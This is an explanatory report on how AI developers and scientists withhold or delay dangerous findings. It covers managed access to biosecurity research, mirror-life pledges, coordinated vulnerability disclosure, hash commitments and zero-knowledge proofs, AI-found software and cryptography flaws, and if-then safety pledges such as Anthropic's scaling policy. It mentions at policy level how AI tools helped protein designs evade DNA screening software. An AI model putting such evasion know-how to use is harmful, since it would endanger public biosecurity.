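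Much still depends on guidance from the funding agencies. The policy sets the deadline at 120 days in one passage and 180 in another, so the guidance is due in either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the flagged projects paused until its own requirements are in place. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes updated after 16 November, still advised institutions to watch for the guidance.

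The federal government still has little control over private research, as in 1976. A university that receives federal money must report dangerous work even when someone else funds it. The policy only encourages companies without federal money to adopt similar checks, and warns that failing to do so may affect their eligibility for it later. The government acknowledges that it would need a new law to stop all such research. The policy also doesn't restrict purely computational work unless it involves a foreign country or institution of concern, so a company may train an AI model that designs new biological agents without violating the policy.

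The largest AI developers, unlike universities, pay for their research with investors' money and sales, so the threat of losing federal grants for five years would barely affect them. A funder's conditions would work best on academic AI laboratories and on start-ups that depend on a single investor or on donated computing power.

### A gatekeeper for one paper

In 2025 *Science* published a paper in two parts, one public and one restricted, which it had been unable to do with the bird flu research. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether an order is dangerous. A team led by Microsoft researchers found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that the software often missed them. The team worked with DNA companies to improve the software before publishing, but the details could still have helped someone get around it.

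The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that *Science* rejected the team's first version because the description was too vague for others to reproduce the work. The journal wanted enough detail to check the claims, but the authors were trying to keep that detail from people who would misuse it. Their solution was managed access through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva. It was the first time *Science* had used such a system.

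The paper makes its main findings public. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, IBBIS holds sensitive data and computer code and manages their release.

1. A researcher applies to IBBIS and gives a name, an institution and the intended use.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist with a relevant project.
3. The committee considers the request against the hazard of the material, which ranges from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software.
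4. A successful applicant signs an agreement on how to use the material, which includes a duty not to disclose it.
5. IBBIS can make material public when the risk has passed, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes.

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and one of the authors, endowed the nonprofit to run the system. A company usually shouldn't pay the body that controls access to its research, but an endowment is less troubling than an annual fee because the company can't threaten to withhold money it has already given. The system is also meant to last for decades, so its funding shouldn't depend on anyone's continuing interest. Neither the applicants nor the journal has to pay.

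This was easier than sharing the bird flu details for several reasons. The people who clearly needed the material were mainly those who design or test DNA screening, a much smaller group than the world's flu laboratories. A nonprofit held the withheld files, so freedom-of-information requests to the US government would not reach them. The authors had also built the system before publication, while *Science* could still refuse to print the paper.

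IBBIS's agreements bind the people who receive the files. Microsoft's researchers also know the methods, and the published steps include no penalty if the authors later release them. A contract could give IBBIS the power to impose one. For example, a developer could agree to pay IBBIS a large sum if it released restricted material without the committee's consent. Without such a contract, managed access does little to stop a developer from breaking its promise, although it helps one that wants to keep it.

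Other groups want similar systems for AI tools themselves. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, proposes sorting biological AI models by risk and verifying the people who use the riskier ones. This would work for a model that runs on its developer's computers, but not for one whose weights are already public.

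### Promises about mirror life

The newest pledges in biology concern mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would consist of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had previously worked towards creating such a bacterium, warned in *Science* that it might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and spread without natural predators. They urged that nobody create one.

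Scientists disagree about the danger of mirror organisms. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that several doubt anyone could build one soon. In *Danger in the mirror*, Ireland (2026) gives the usual estimate of 10 to 30 years and notes that the evidence about immune systems is weaker than the evidence that existing antibiotics would fail.

The pledges vary in strength. Participants at a conference held at Asilomar in February 2025, fifty years after the first Asilomar conference, signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. A bioethics committee of UNESCO, the United Nations' science and culture agency, recommended a worldwide moratorium as a precaution. Neither group can punish a scientist who goes ahead. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term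 Resilience in London, told Ireland he was disappointed that no major scientific body had yet declared a moratorium, even on work aimed directly at creating mirror life.

Funders have begun to provide some of the missing enforcement. Several in the United States have said they will not fund the creation of mirror organisms, among them Renaissance Philanthropy, which published its refusal in November 2025. The July 2026 US policy goes further by classifying it as dangerous research, which bars federal funding. In 2019, the National Science Foundation had awarded $4 million to a team that hoped to build mirror cells. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that others might misuse. Public funders in China and the European Union also supported related projects, and Ireland reports no comparable refusal from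 either.

Some funders have made a broader promise by signing NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024). They agree to review the safety and security of projects before funding them, and to check afterwards whether the researchers followed good practice. These reviews could catch a mirror-life project, but each funder decides for itself what to refuse.

So far, these promises have been easy to keep. BBC Science Focus reports that no research group is known to be trying to create mirror life, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes that mirror bacteria seem to lack substantial benefits. Researchers are more likely to be tempted by useful work that leads part of the way. Drug companies want mirror-image molecules because the body breaks them down more slowly, and a mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that cells use to build proteins, could make them more cheaply. It would also remove one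 of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. Fady would rather nobody built a mirror ribosome, but could accept it if researchers never put it into a cell. Funders that have refused only to pay for a complete organism have not yet said what they will do about the ribosome, and deciding would be easier now than after a company has invested in one.

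## What does computer security show about withholding findings for a fixed time?

Security researchers routinely withhold the software flaws they find, but usually only for weeks or months. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells a product's maker about a flaw and delays publication until the maker has repaired it or a deadline passes. Researchers mostly keep their promises to wait because the delay is short and the repair removes most of the danger. In 2026 AI developers applied the practice to thousands of flaws their models had found. They also had to decide how to disclose weaknesses in encryption itself, which take years to repair.

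### From report to publication

The process usually has five steps.

1. The finder sends the manufacturer a private report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw, and states when the details will become public.
2. The manufacturer acknowledges the report and checks whether the flaw is real and how serious it is.
3. The manufacturer writes and tests a repair, often with the finder's help.
4. If the deadline arrives first, the finder decides whether to allow more time.
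5. The finder publishes the details, and the flaw usually gets a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE).

A finder can also ask a coordinator to contact the manufacturer. The best known is CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its staff first try to verify the report, and may turn down a valid one if the flaw is minor or they lack time. CERT/CC (2000) announced its 45-day deadline in an October 2000 message to a security mailing list, and still uses it. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, allows 90 days. The table draws on CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* and the policy that Google Project Zero (2019) keeps up to date.

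| | CERT/CC | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 45 days, with or without a repair | 90 days, with or without a repair |
| After a timely repair | No fixed extra wait | Details follow 30 days later, so that users can install the repair |
| Extra time | Negotiable | 14 days, if the manufacturer commits to a repair within them |
| Attackers already use the flaw | May publish earlier | 7 days |
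| Other exceptions | Very serious or trivial threats, and repairs that require changing a technical standard | Google extended the deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases |

Project Zero added the 30-day wait in 2021. In July 2025 it began a trial in which it publishes the manufacturer, the product, the report date and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. Willis (2025) explains that one company often fixes a component that other companies build into their products, and users are safe only once they have installed the update. Those other companies can learn from an early notice that a fix is coming. The trial was still running in November 2026, when Project Zero listed a flaw in Apple's macOS that it had reported on 30 October, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

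Outsiders can therefore see that Project Zero is withholding something and when it has promised to stop. The team argues that the notice gives attackers almost no useful information, because all complex software has flaws. An AI developer that announced it was withholding a much cheaper way to train dangerous systems would reveal far more.

### Why the finder sets the deadline

For more than a decade, Google's researchers let manufacturers choose when a flaw became public. Manufacturers took over six months to repair many flaws and never repaired some. A manufacturer has to pay for a repair, and it gains little by hurrying if it believes only the finder knows about the problem. But attackers often find the same flaws, so customers bear the risk of the delay. A deadline set by the finder gives the manufacturer a reason to hurry, because its customers will learn on a known date if it has left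 them exposed.

Between February 2015, when Google Project Zero introduced a 14-day extension to its 90-day deadline, and July 2025, the team closed or published 1,927 cases. Manufacturers repaired 1,629 of the flaws within 90 days and another 238 within the extension. Project Zero published the remaining 60, about 3%, without a repair. Of the 298 flaws still open on day 90, manufacturers repaired four-fifths in the next two weeks, which suggests they were working to the deadline. Project Zero also reports that one manufacturer responded 40% faster over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. General improvements in the industry may explain part of these changes.

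The threat to publish also suffers from time inconsistency. When a deadline arrives without a fix, waiting a little longer may seem better for users, but if Project Zero always waited, manufacturers would learn to ignore its deadlines. It has made only ten exceptions, which makes the threat believable. The longest exception, 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that affected most of the world's computers.

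Project Zero also argues that publishing a few unrepaired flaws does little harm, because an attacker usually has to combine several flaws and do a lot more work. Anyone skilled enough to do that, it argues, could probably have found another way in. This argument is weaker for AI, since a single set of model weights can be useful by itself.

### A wait that ends

A temporary promise costs the researcher much less than a permanent one. Let C be the value of the credit for a discovery, and s the chance in any year that somebody else publishes it first. Waiting t years then costs the researcher, on average,

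C × [1 − (1 − s)ᵗ].

If s is 20%, a developer loses about 5% of the credit by waiting 90 days, about 67% by waiting five years, and all of it by never publishing. A penalty for breaking a 90-day promise therefore only has to outweigh the benefit of publishing a little early. A short promise also leaves less time for the reward for breaking it to grow or for new managers to take over.

Under the deadline, the finder of a flaw agrees not to publish it immediately, and the manufacturer can't delay publication indefinitely. An AI developer withholding its own training method has no counterpart to the manufacturer, because nobody else has to act before it can safely publish the method.

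### Fingerprints of a withheld document

A researcher who waits to publish can still claim credit for a discovery by releasing a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the document. Anyone who later receives the document can repeat the calculation and check that the fingerprints match. With a good hash function, changing a single comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can recover the document from the fingerprint.

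Suppose a developer wants to commit itself to a test score of 73 without revealing it. A toy hash function squares the score and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997, which gives 344 for a score of 73. However, an outsider can hash every score from 0 to 99 and discover that only 73 gives 344.

The developer therefore picks a random number, say 58, and puts it in front of the score. The fingerprint of 5873 is 914, and the developer publishes only that. Twenty combinations of a two-digit random number and a two-digit score give 914, so an outsider cannot tell which one is right. Later the developer reveals 58 and 73, and anyone can check that 5873 gives 914. If the developer changed the score to 74 and kept the same random number, the fingerprint would be 697 instead of 914.

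The toy version still lets the developer cheat by claiming that the random number was 01 and the score was 9, because 109 also gives 914. Real hash functions make this practically impossible. SHA-3-512, for example, has about 10¹⁵⁴ possible fingerprints, and nobody knows how to find two documents that share one. Real random values are also much longer, often 128 binary digits, so an outsider would have to try up to 3.4 × 10³⁸ values for each document they wanted to test.

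Leaving the random value out of a hash can expose a secret within hours. In late November 2026 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed on an unpublished Anthropic paper, posted a hash of its title without adding a random value. By 7:10 the next morning, someone had worked out the title, according to the timeline in Mowshowitz's (2026) *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

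A hash commitment is a digital fingerprint of a document, released while the document itself stays secret. It lets outsiders check later that the document has not changed, and it helps the author claim credit. It does not stop the author from publishing the document early or showing it to a favoured customer, and it does not oblige the author to reveal anything. A developer could publish separate hashes of ten test results and later reveal only the three favourable ones, although outsiders would at least know that seven were missing. A hash also cannot show that the document is true, and it proves a date only if somebody outside the firm recorded when the hash appeared.

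### The flaws that Claude found

Anthropic has used hash commitments on a large scale. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of the Mythos 5 model that the US government restricted in June. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes the model as strikingly good at computer security and introduces Project Glasswing, an effort to use it to protect the world's most critical software.

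Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that Mythos Preview and other Claude models have found in open-source software. Each entry starts as a SHA-3-512 fingerprint and a date. Once Anthropic has reported the flaw to the software's maintainers, it adds the flaw's discovery date and estimated severity. It names the software and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, the fingerprint stays on the list with a note.

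On 2 November 2026 the ledger held 7,349 fingerprints. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of repairs for 629. Its list of public CVE records had 95 entries covering 91 separate findings, and a second list of security advisories added others, so at least 91 findings had been revealed. The great majority of the fingerprints still represented flaws that were not public. Anthropic doesn't separate the findings of Mythos Preview from those of its other models.

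The ledger makes it harder for Anthropic to rewrite a finding or drop one unnoticed. But the dates come from Anthropic's own records, and the company acknowledges that a date may be earlier than the day it computed or posted the fingerprint. A rival claiming the same discovery would have to rely on someone's saved copy of the page. Sending each fingerprint to an independent timestamping service on the day of discovery would solve this.

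Known repairs covered only 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported, while manufacturers repaired 97% of Project Zero's by its deadline. The figures aren't directly comparable, because many of Anthropic's reports were recent, but they suggest that AI can find flaws faster than people can handle them. Claude had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those reviewed. Anthropic calls this human review the bottleneck. A deadline can push a large company to hire more engineers, but it has much less effect on an open-source project run by a few volunteers.

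### Proof without the method

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. For example, you can prove to a colour-blind friend that a red ball and a green ball differ, even though they look identical to the friend. The friend holds them behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You say whether they swapped. If the balls were identical, you would be right only half the time, and the chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend can be almost certain that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red.

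Mathematicians can construct similar proofs about documents and computer programs. A hash shows only that someone has committed to a particular version of a document, which might be nonsense. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the document has a particular property without revealing the document.

In March 2026, Babbush and Neven of Google announced in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that a future quantum computer could break elliptic curve cryptography, which protects most cryptocurrencies and much of the web, with about a twentieth of the hardware in earlier estimates. No such computer exists yet. After consulting the US government, the team published its estimate and a proof that it had designs supporting the estimate, but kept the designs secret. Babbush and Neven urged other research teams to do the same.

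The proof also had a fault. About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits published a rival proof that appeared to improve on Google's result in every respect. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the company had exploited bugs in Google's code that let a false proof pass, and had made no scientific advance. Google repaired the code, and its scientific claims still stood. But for those two weeks, outsiders had been relying on a proof that did not guarantee what it seemed to.

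The designs stayed secret for two months. Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who found the main improvement, had wanted to publish them but met resistance, and the proof was a compromise. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) says that André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, then published designs that needed similar resources and slightly improved one of the figures. Schrottenloher had read the Google team's earlier papers, one of which already contained the key idea.

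Gidney expects other attempts to fail too. Announcing that you have a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Criminals and governments also learn from the announcement whom to threaten. Gidney now thinks the team "should just publish openly". Gidney preferred publication from the start, but the solution's rediscovery after two months is good evidence for this view. Two months is long enough to repair many programs, but not to replace the internet's cryptography.

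An AI developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show a regulator or a funder that it has a certain result. Proving that a training method works would be much harder than proving a fact about a short program, because the proof would have to cover an enormous training run. The developer's earlier papers might also reveal the secret, as Google's did.

### When the repair takes years

No single company can repair a mathematical weakness in encryption, so such weaknesses are a closer parallel to AI training methods than ordinary software flaws are. In 2026, developers handled several such findings in quite different ways.

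The easiest case concerned the RSA cipher with keys of only 1,024 bits. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways to lower the cost of attacks on these keys. DeepMind announced the findings in early November. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure, and American standards had stopped approving the shorter ones for new signatures more than a decade before. DeepMind could therefore announce the weaknesses when longer keys were already in wide use, and the news gave the owners of old systems a reason to switch to them.

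Anthropic had a similarly easy choice with HAWK, a proposed digital-signature scheme in which Mythos Preview found a weakness. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, then published the result in July and notified the mailing list of NIST, the US standards agency. Anthropic says it also gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. HAWK was still a candidate for a standard, so its designers could respond before it was widely used.

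In November, Anthropic arranged a short outside review of some more worrying results. Unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of NIST's new standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. Anthropic shared the work with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) on 16 November, according to the group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The group has 21 cryptographers, most of them at universities, and advises on how to disclose such results. Two weeks later, it published its opinion that the attack was far less practical than existing ones, and Anthropic released the main papers the same day.

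Even two weeks of silence led to false alarms. The group's website mentioned a "forthcoming statement" before the statement was available, and people speculated that an AI company had broken RSA with 2,048-bit keys. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* that Germany's federal cybersecurity agency said it was examining that claim. A developer that plans to withhold a finding should probably agree in advance on a short public description of what the finding does not affect.

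The hardest case became public on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

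The remedy is to replace the older ciphers with post-quantum ones. The National Security Agency called for an immediate move on 2 December, and eight companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, backed the move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that he had received a private briefing. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Prince advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. Defenders could therefore start work without knowing the method.

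Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems off the old ciphers by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. They have announced no date or condition for publishing the methods. For now, withholding the methods also protects the two companies, since weak encryption could expose their own secrets. Once they have moved, they will lose less by publishing, but hospitals and small banks may still use the old ciphers. A promise to wait should therefore depend on how far the wider internet has moved, not just on how far the companies have.

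### Review dates and defensive milestones

Coordinated disclosure works poorly for AI training methods. A software flaw loses most of its value to attackers after users install the repair, but a training method can't be patched and keeps working. Waiting may even make publishing it more dangerous. Suppose a method requires $100 million of computing today and the cost halves every year. After five years it would cost about $3 million, so if a fixed expiry date released it then, far more groups could afford to use it.

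A review date would be safer. An outside panel could examine the withheld method every year and decide whether to release all of it, release part of it or keep it secret. The agreement must also specify what happens if the panel fails to decide. For a training method, the restriction should continue, since publication is irreversible. For test results that show a danger, the default should be to publish them without the details that would help someone reproduce the danger, because a developer might otherwise use the panel's delay to hide embarrassing findings.

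For some methods, the developer could instead promise silence until defenders reach a specific milestone. For a method that makes models much better at finding software flaws, the milestone might be that defenders have used such a model to search a list of critical programs and users have installed repairs for 90% of the serious flaws. Willis's point about updates applies here, since a repair doesn't protect users until they install it. Anthropic's ledger suggests that such a milestone could be far off. For the encryption weaknesses, companies that carry a large share of web traffic could measure how much of it uses post-quantum methods. Even full migration would not protect messages that attackers recorded earlier and can decrypt later.

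Someone other than the developer has to measure the milestone, and it has to be difficult to meet by accident or by changing a definition, as happened with artificial general intelligence in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Some dangers have no obvious milestone. If a method produced systems that people could not reliably control, the defence would be a way to control them, and nobody can say when that will exist. The restriction could then only be reviewed repeatedly, and the researchers would have to stay silent almost permanently.

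A review should also follow if a rival publishes an equivalent method. The developer could then prove that it had the method first if it had filed a fingerprint of the method with an outside body at the time of discovery. This would remove one motive for racing to publish, but the developer could still have a financial motive to publish sooner.

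## Do public if-then pledges bind the companies that make them?

An if-then pledge is a public promise to take a stated step if a stated trigger occurs. A developer can make one without finding a counterparty or depositing any money, so it is the easiest device to adopt or abandon. At least a dozen AI companies have published such pledges since 2023. Most concern model releases, and hardly any concern research papers. The best known, Anthropic's promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, lasted from September 2023 to February 2026.

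### If capability X, then precaution Y

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to develop the idea of if-then pledges in 2023. He explained it a year later in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a primer for the Carnegie Endowment. A developer promises to have precautions Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay release or further training until they are. Karnofsky calls X a tripwire. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on such a pledge, because those who think the danger is remote expect the pledge to require little more than some testing.

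In his main example, the tripwire is the ability to coach an attacker who has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A model crosses it if its coaching would give the attacker a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may offer such a model only in ways that reliably keep the advice from users, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. If it can't do both, it shouldn't even keep the model.

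Nobody can test for this tripwire directly, since that would mean asking volunteers to make and release a weapon. Testers can instead give volunteers similar laboratory tasks with harmless materials, or ask the model questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes may or may not be close. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer by starting the precautions when tests indicate that the capability is near.

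In Karnofsky's one example about publication, a company promises not to publish the weights of a model that has crossed the tripwire, because anyone with the weights can remove its safeguards. He leaves open whether that would be wise, because open models have especially large benefits, and a risk that justifies guarding a private model might not justify giving up an open one. He does not expect voluntary pledges to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He sees the pledges as prototypes for rules that auditors and regulators would later enforce.

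### A model pledge for research

A pledge about research has to define the forbidden material much more carefully than a pledge about releasing a model. The table compares a possible draft with wording a company might prefer.

| Part | Draft pledge | Vaguer wording | The developer's escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A named outside tester reports that any of our models, released or not, scores 60% or more on a fixed set of weapon-related planning tasks, or we fail to submit a new model within 30 days of training it | "If our models become dangerous" | It disputes the meaning of "dangerous" or never runs the test |
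| Material | The model's weights and code, the training methods on a list we file with the judge, and test details that would let a reader repeat the result, whether in a paper, a talk, a patent or a private briefing | "Sensitive research" | It publishes the method as a general idea or tells a customer privately |
| Duration | Until the judge finds that publication would add little to what outsiders can already do, with a review every year | "As long as necessary" | It decides that the need has passed |
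| Judge | Three experts whom a scientific academy appoints, and pays from a fund we cannot withdraw | "After careful review" | Its own managers do the reviewing |
| Penalty | We announce any breach within seven days and forfeit $50 million held in escrow | "We will hold ourselves accountable" | It apologises |

One vague part can make the other four ineffective. Suppose the tester reports a score of 65% in March, and the developer files the method that produced it with the judge. In June a rival publishes a paper that looks similar. Under the vague duration clause, the developer can announce that secrecy is no longer needed and publish its own paper the same week. The draft would require it to first persuade the experts that the rival's paper already gives readers the same ability.

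The duty to submit each new model for testing matters as much as the score, because without it a developer that suspects a model would exceed the threshold can avoid the test.

The pledge also needs a rule for changing it. Otherwise, the developer can comply until it wants to publish and then rewrite the terms. Following Kydland and Prescott's advice on tax policy, the developer could promise to give a year's notice before weakening the pledge and not to apply any change to material it is already withholding.

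### What a good name is worth

Without money in escrow, a pledge relies on a reputational bond, which is the future business, staff and goodwill that a firm would lose if people saw it break its word. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler gave the standard analysis in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). They asked why a firm would deliver good quality when buyers can't check it before paying and no court will enforce the promise. A firm that cheats saves money once and then loses its customers, but losing them doesn't hurt a firm that was selling at cost. Buyers therefore have to pay a premium large enough that the firm's future premiums are worth more than what it would save by cheating. A firm may also spend money on things that would be worthless if it closed, such as a distinctive shopfront, to show buyers that it plans to stay.

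An AI developer will keep its promise not to publish as long as

p × [L/(1 + r) + L/(1 + r)² + … + L/(1 + r)ᵀ] > G.

L is the yearly profit that depends on people trusting the company, T is the number of years it expects to earn that profit, and r is the interest rate it uses to discount future profit. p is the chance that people detect a breach, and G is the gain from publishing. If L is $100 million, T is ten years and r is 10%, the future profit is worth $614 million today. If p is 50%, the reputational bond is half of that, or $307 million. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time and then all of them together, with money in millions of dollars.

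| Situation | Yearly profit from trust | Years | Reputational bond | Gain from publishing | Keeps its word? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10 | 307 | 200 | Yes |
| Stakes rise | 100 | 10 | 307 | 400 | No |
| Horizon shortens | 100 | 3 | 124 | 200 | No |
| Rivals defect | 40 | 10 | 123 | 200 | No |
| All three | 40 | 3 | 50 | 400 | No |

When the stakes rise, a company gains more by breaking its promise, while the damage to its reputation stays the same. The company can also start to care less about its long-term reputation because it expects a sale or a change of management, or because it believes AI will soon transform its whole market. If rivals break similar promises, the company loses less by joining them, since customers and recruits have nowhere more trustworthy to go. More powerful AI could easily bring about all three changes at once, so concern for its reputation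 would restrain the company least when the promise mattered most.

Publication also differs from the sale of shoddy goods in who is harmed. In Klein and Leffler's model, cheated buyers punish the firm by no longer buying from it. An AI company's customers lose nothing when it publishes a training method, and may gain from cheaper competitors. Most of the people put at risk buy nothing from the company, so any punishment would have to come from employees, governments and customers who object on principle.

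### What companies have promised about publication

When OpenAI announced itself in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. In its April 2018 Charter, it said that it still published most of its AI research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". This is the "open now, closed later" plan that Bostrom described. But the Charter only forecast the change and set no condition that would trigger it, so nobody could tell when the forecast had come true. In March 2023 OpenAI left the size, hardware, training data and training method out of its report on GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. The Charter allowed this, but it would also have allowed OpenAI to publish everything.

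The staged release of GPT-2 was more specific. OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) in February 2019, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. It published the full version, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November, after reporting no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI set the timetable and judged the evidence itself. It had promised only to reconsider its decision, so almost nothing it did could have broken that promise.

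Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI ran something close to an if-then test. Its researchers trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They found that it stayed below the "High" level in the company's own safety framework, and OpenAI then published the weights. OpenAI was right to run the test before an irreversible step. But the result allowed the release it wanted, so we can't tell what it would have done after a bad result.

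Anthropic said in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it generally does not publish research on making models more capable, because it does not want to speed up progress. It had also trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and chosen not to release it at the time. Anthropic was describing a practice and named no end date or anyone to judge compliance, so it could change its mind without breaking a promise.

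Meta moved from openness toward caution. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open-source AI "the path forward". The company's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 included an if-then pledge not to release a model that reached the "high" risk category until Meta had reduced the risk. A model belonged in the top category, "critical", only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so it could stay out of that category if a rival's model was equally dangerous. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He mentioned safety but did not say that any model had crossed any of the framework's risk thresholds.

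### Restraint or commercial secrecy?

The best evidence of why a company withheld a paper is what it gave up by withholding it. OpenAI had no product to protect when it held back GPT-2, so safety is a plausible main reason, although the delay also brought it a lot of publicity. By the time of GPT-4, it had a product and strong competitors, so its two stated reasons, competition and safety, both favored secrecy. Google DeepMind's embargo looks mostly commercial, since managers also stopped papers that made Gemini look bad. Anthropic's silence about its training methods could be sincerely motivated by safety, but it would still help the company's business.

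Anthropic's handling of software flaws is a clearer case of restraint, because the company would gain credit by publishing each flaw immediately. A company that wanted to prove its motives could record its safety and commercial reasons separately with an outside body each time it withholds a paper. If it then published the paper as soon as a competitor caught up, the record would show whether the safety reasons had changed too.

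### Scores for earlier promises

Researchers have studied other voluntary promises by AI companies more systematically. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight commitments to the White House, such as testing models, protecting weights and reporting risks. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They searched each company's own public documents up to the end of 2024 and gave the company a point for each indicator they found enough evidence it had met.

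The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for the leading developers, took the top six places. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the commitment closest to publication restraint. They averaged 17% on it, and eleven scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guarded its weights well and told nobody would get a zero, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in public. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed the companies' behaviour. Wang and colleagues blame the design, since nobody set up a way to monitor the promises. They recommend precise wording, commitments that suit each company's business, and evidence the public can check, such as a report six months after signing.

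At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them. METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025, ten of them from the original sixteen. One of those ten, xAI, had only a draft by the Paris summit. It promised a revised version within three months but took about six to publish it.

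Publishing a framework is also easier than following one. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was honouring its commitments, which included no arbiter to settle the dispute.

### How Anthropic rewrote its pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first detailed if-then pledge from a major developer. In the original version, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company said its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable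 of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy in under three years. In October 2024 it dropped its fixed list of tests and doubled the interval between full assessments from three months to six. It also reviewed its first year under the policy and found that one round of tests had finished three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance (Anthropic, 2026). In March 2025 it gave up a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.

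On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its next security standard so that it no longer required protecting model weights against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it put that standard into effect for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic explained the change by saying that attackers were more likely to get around a model's safeguards than to steal its weights. The reasoning is plausible, as it is for most of the changes, but the timing illustrates the danger of letting a company define a standard it must soon meet.

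Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. It cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It calls its published safety targets "not hard commitments".

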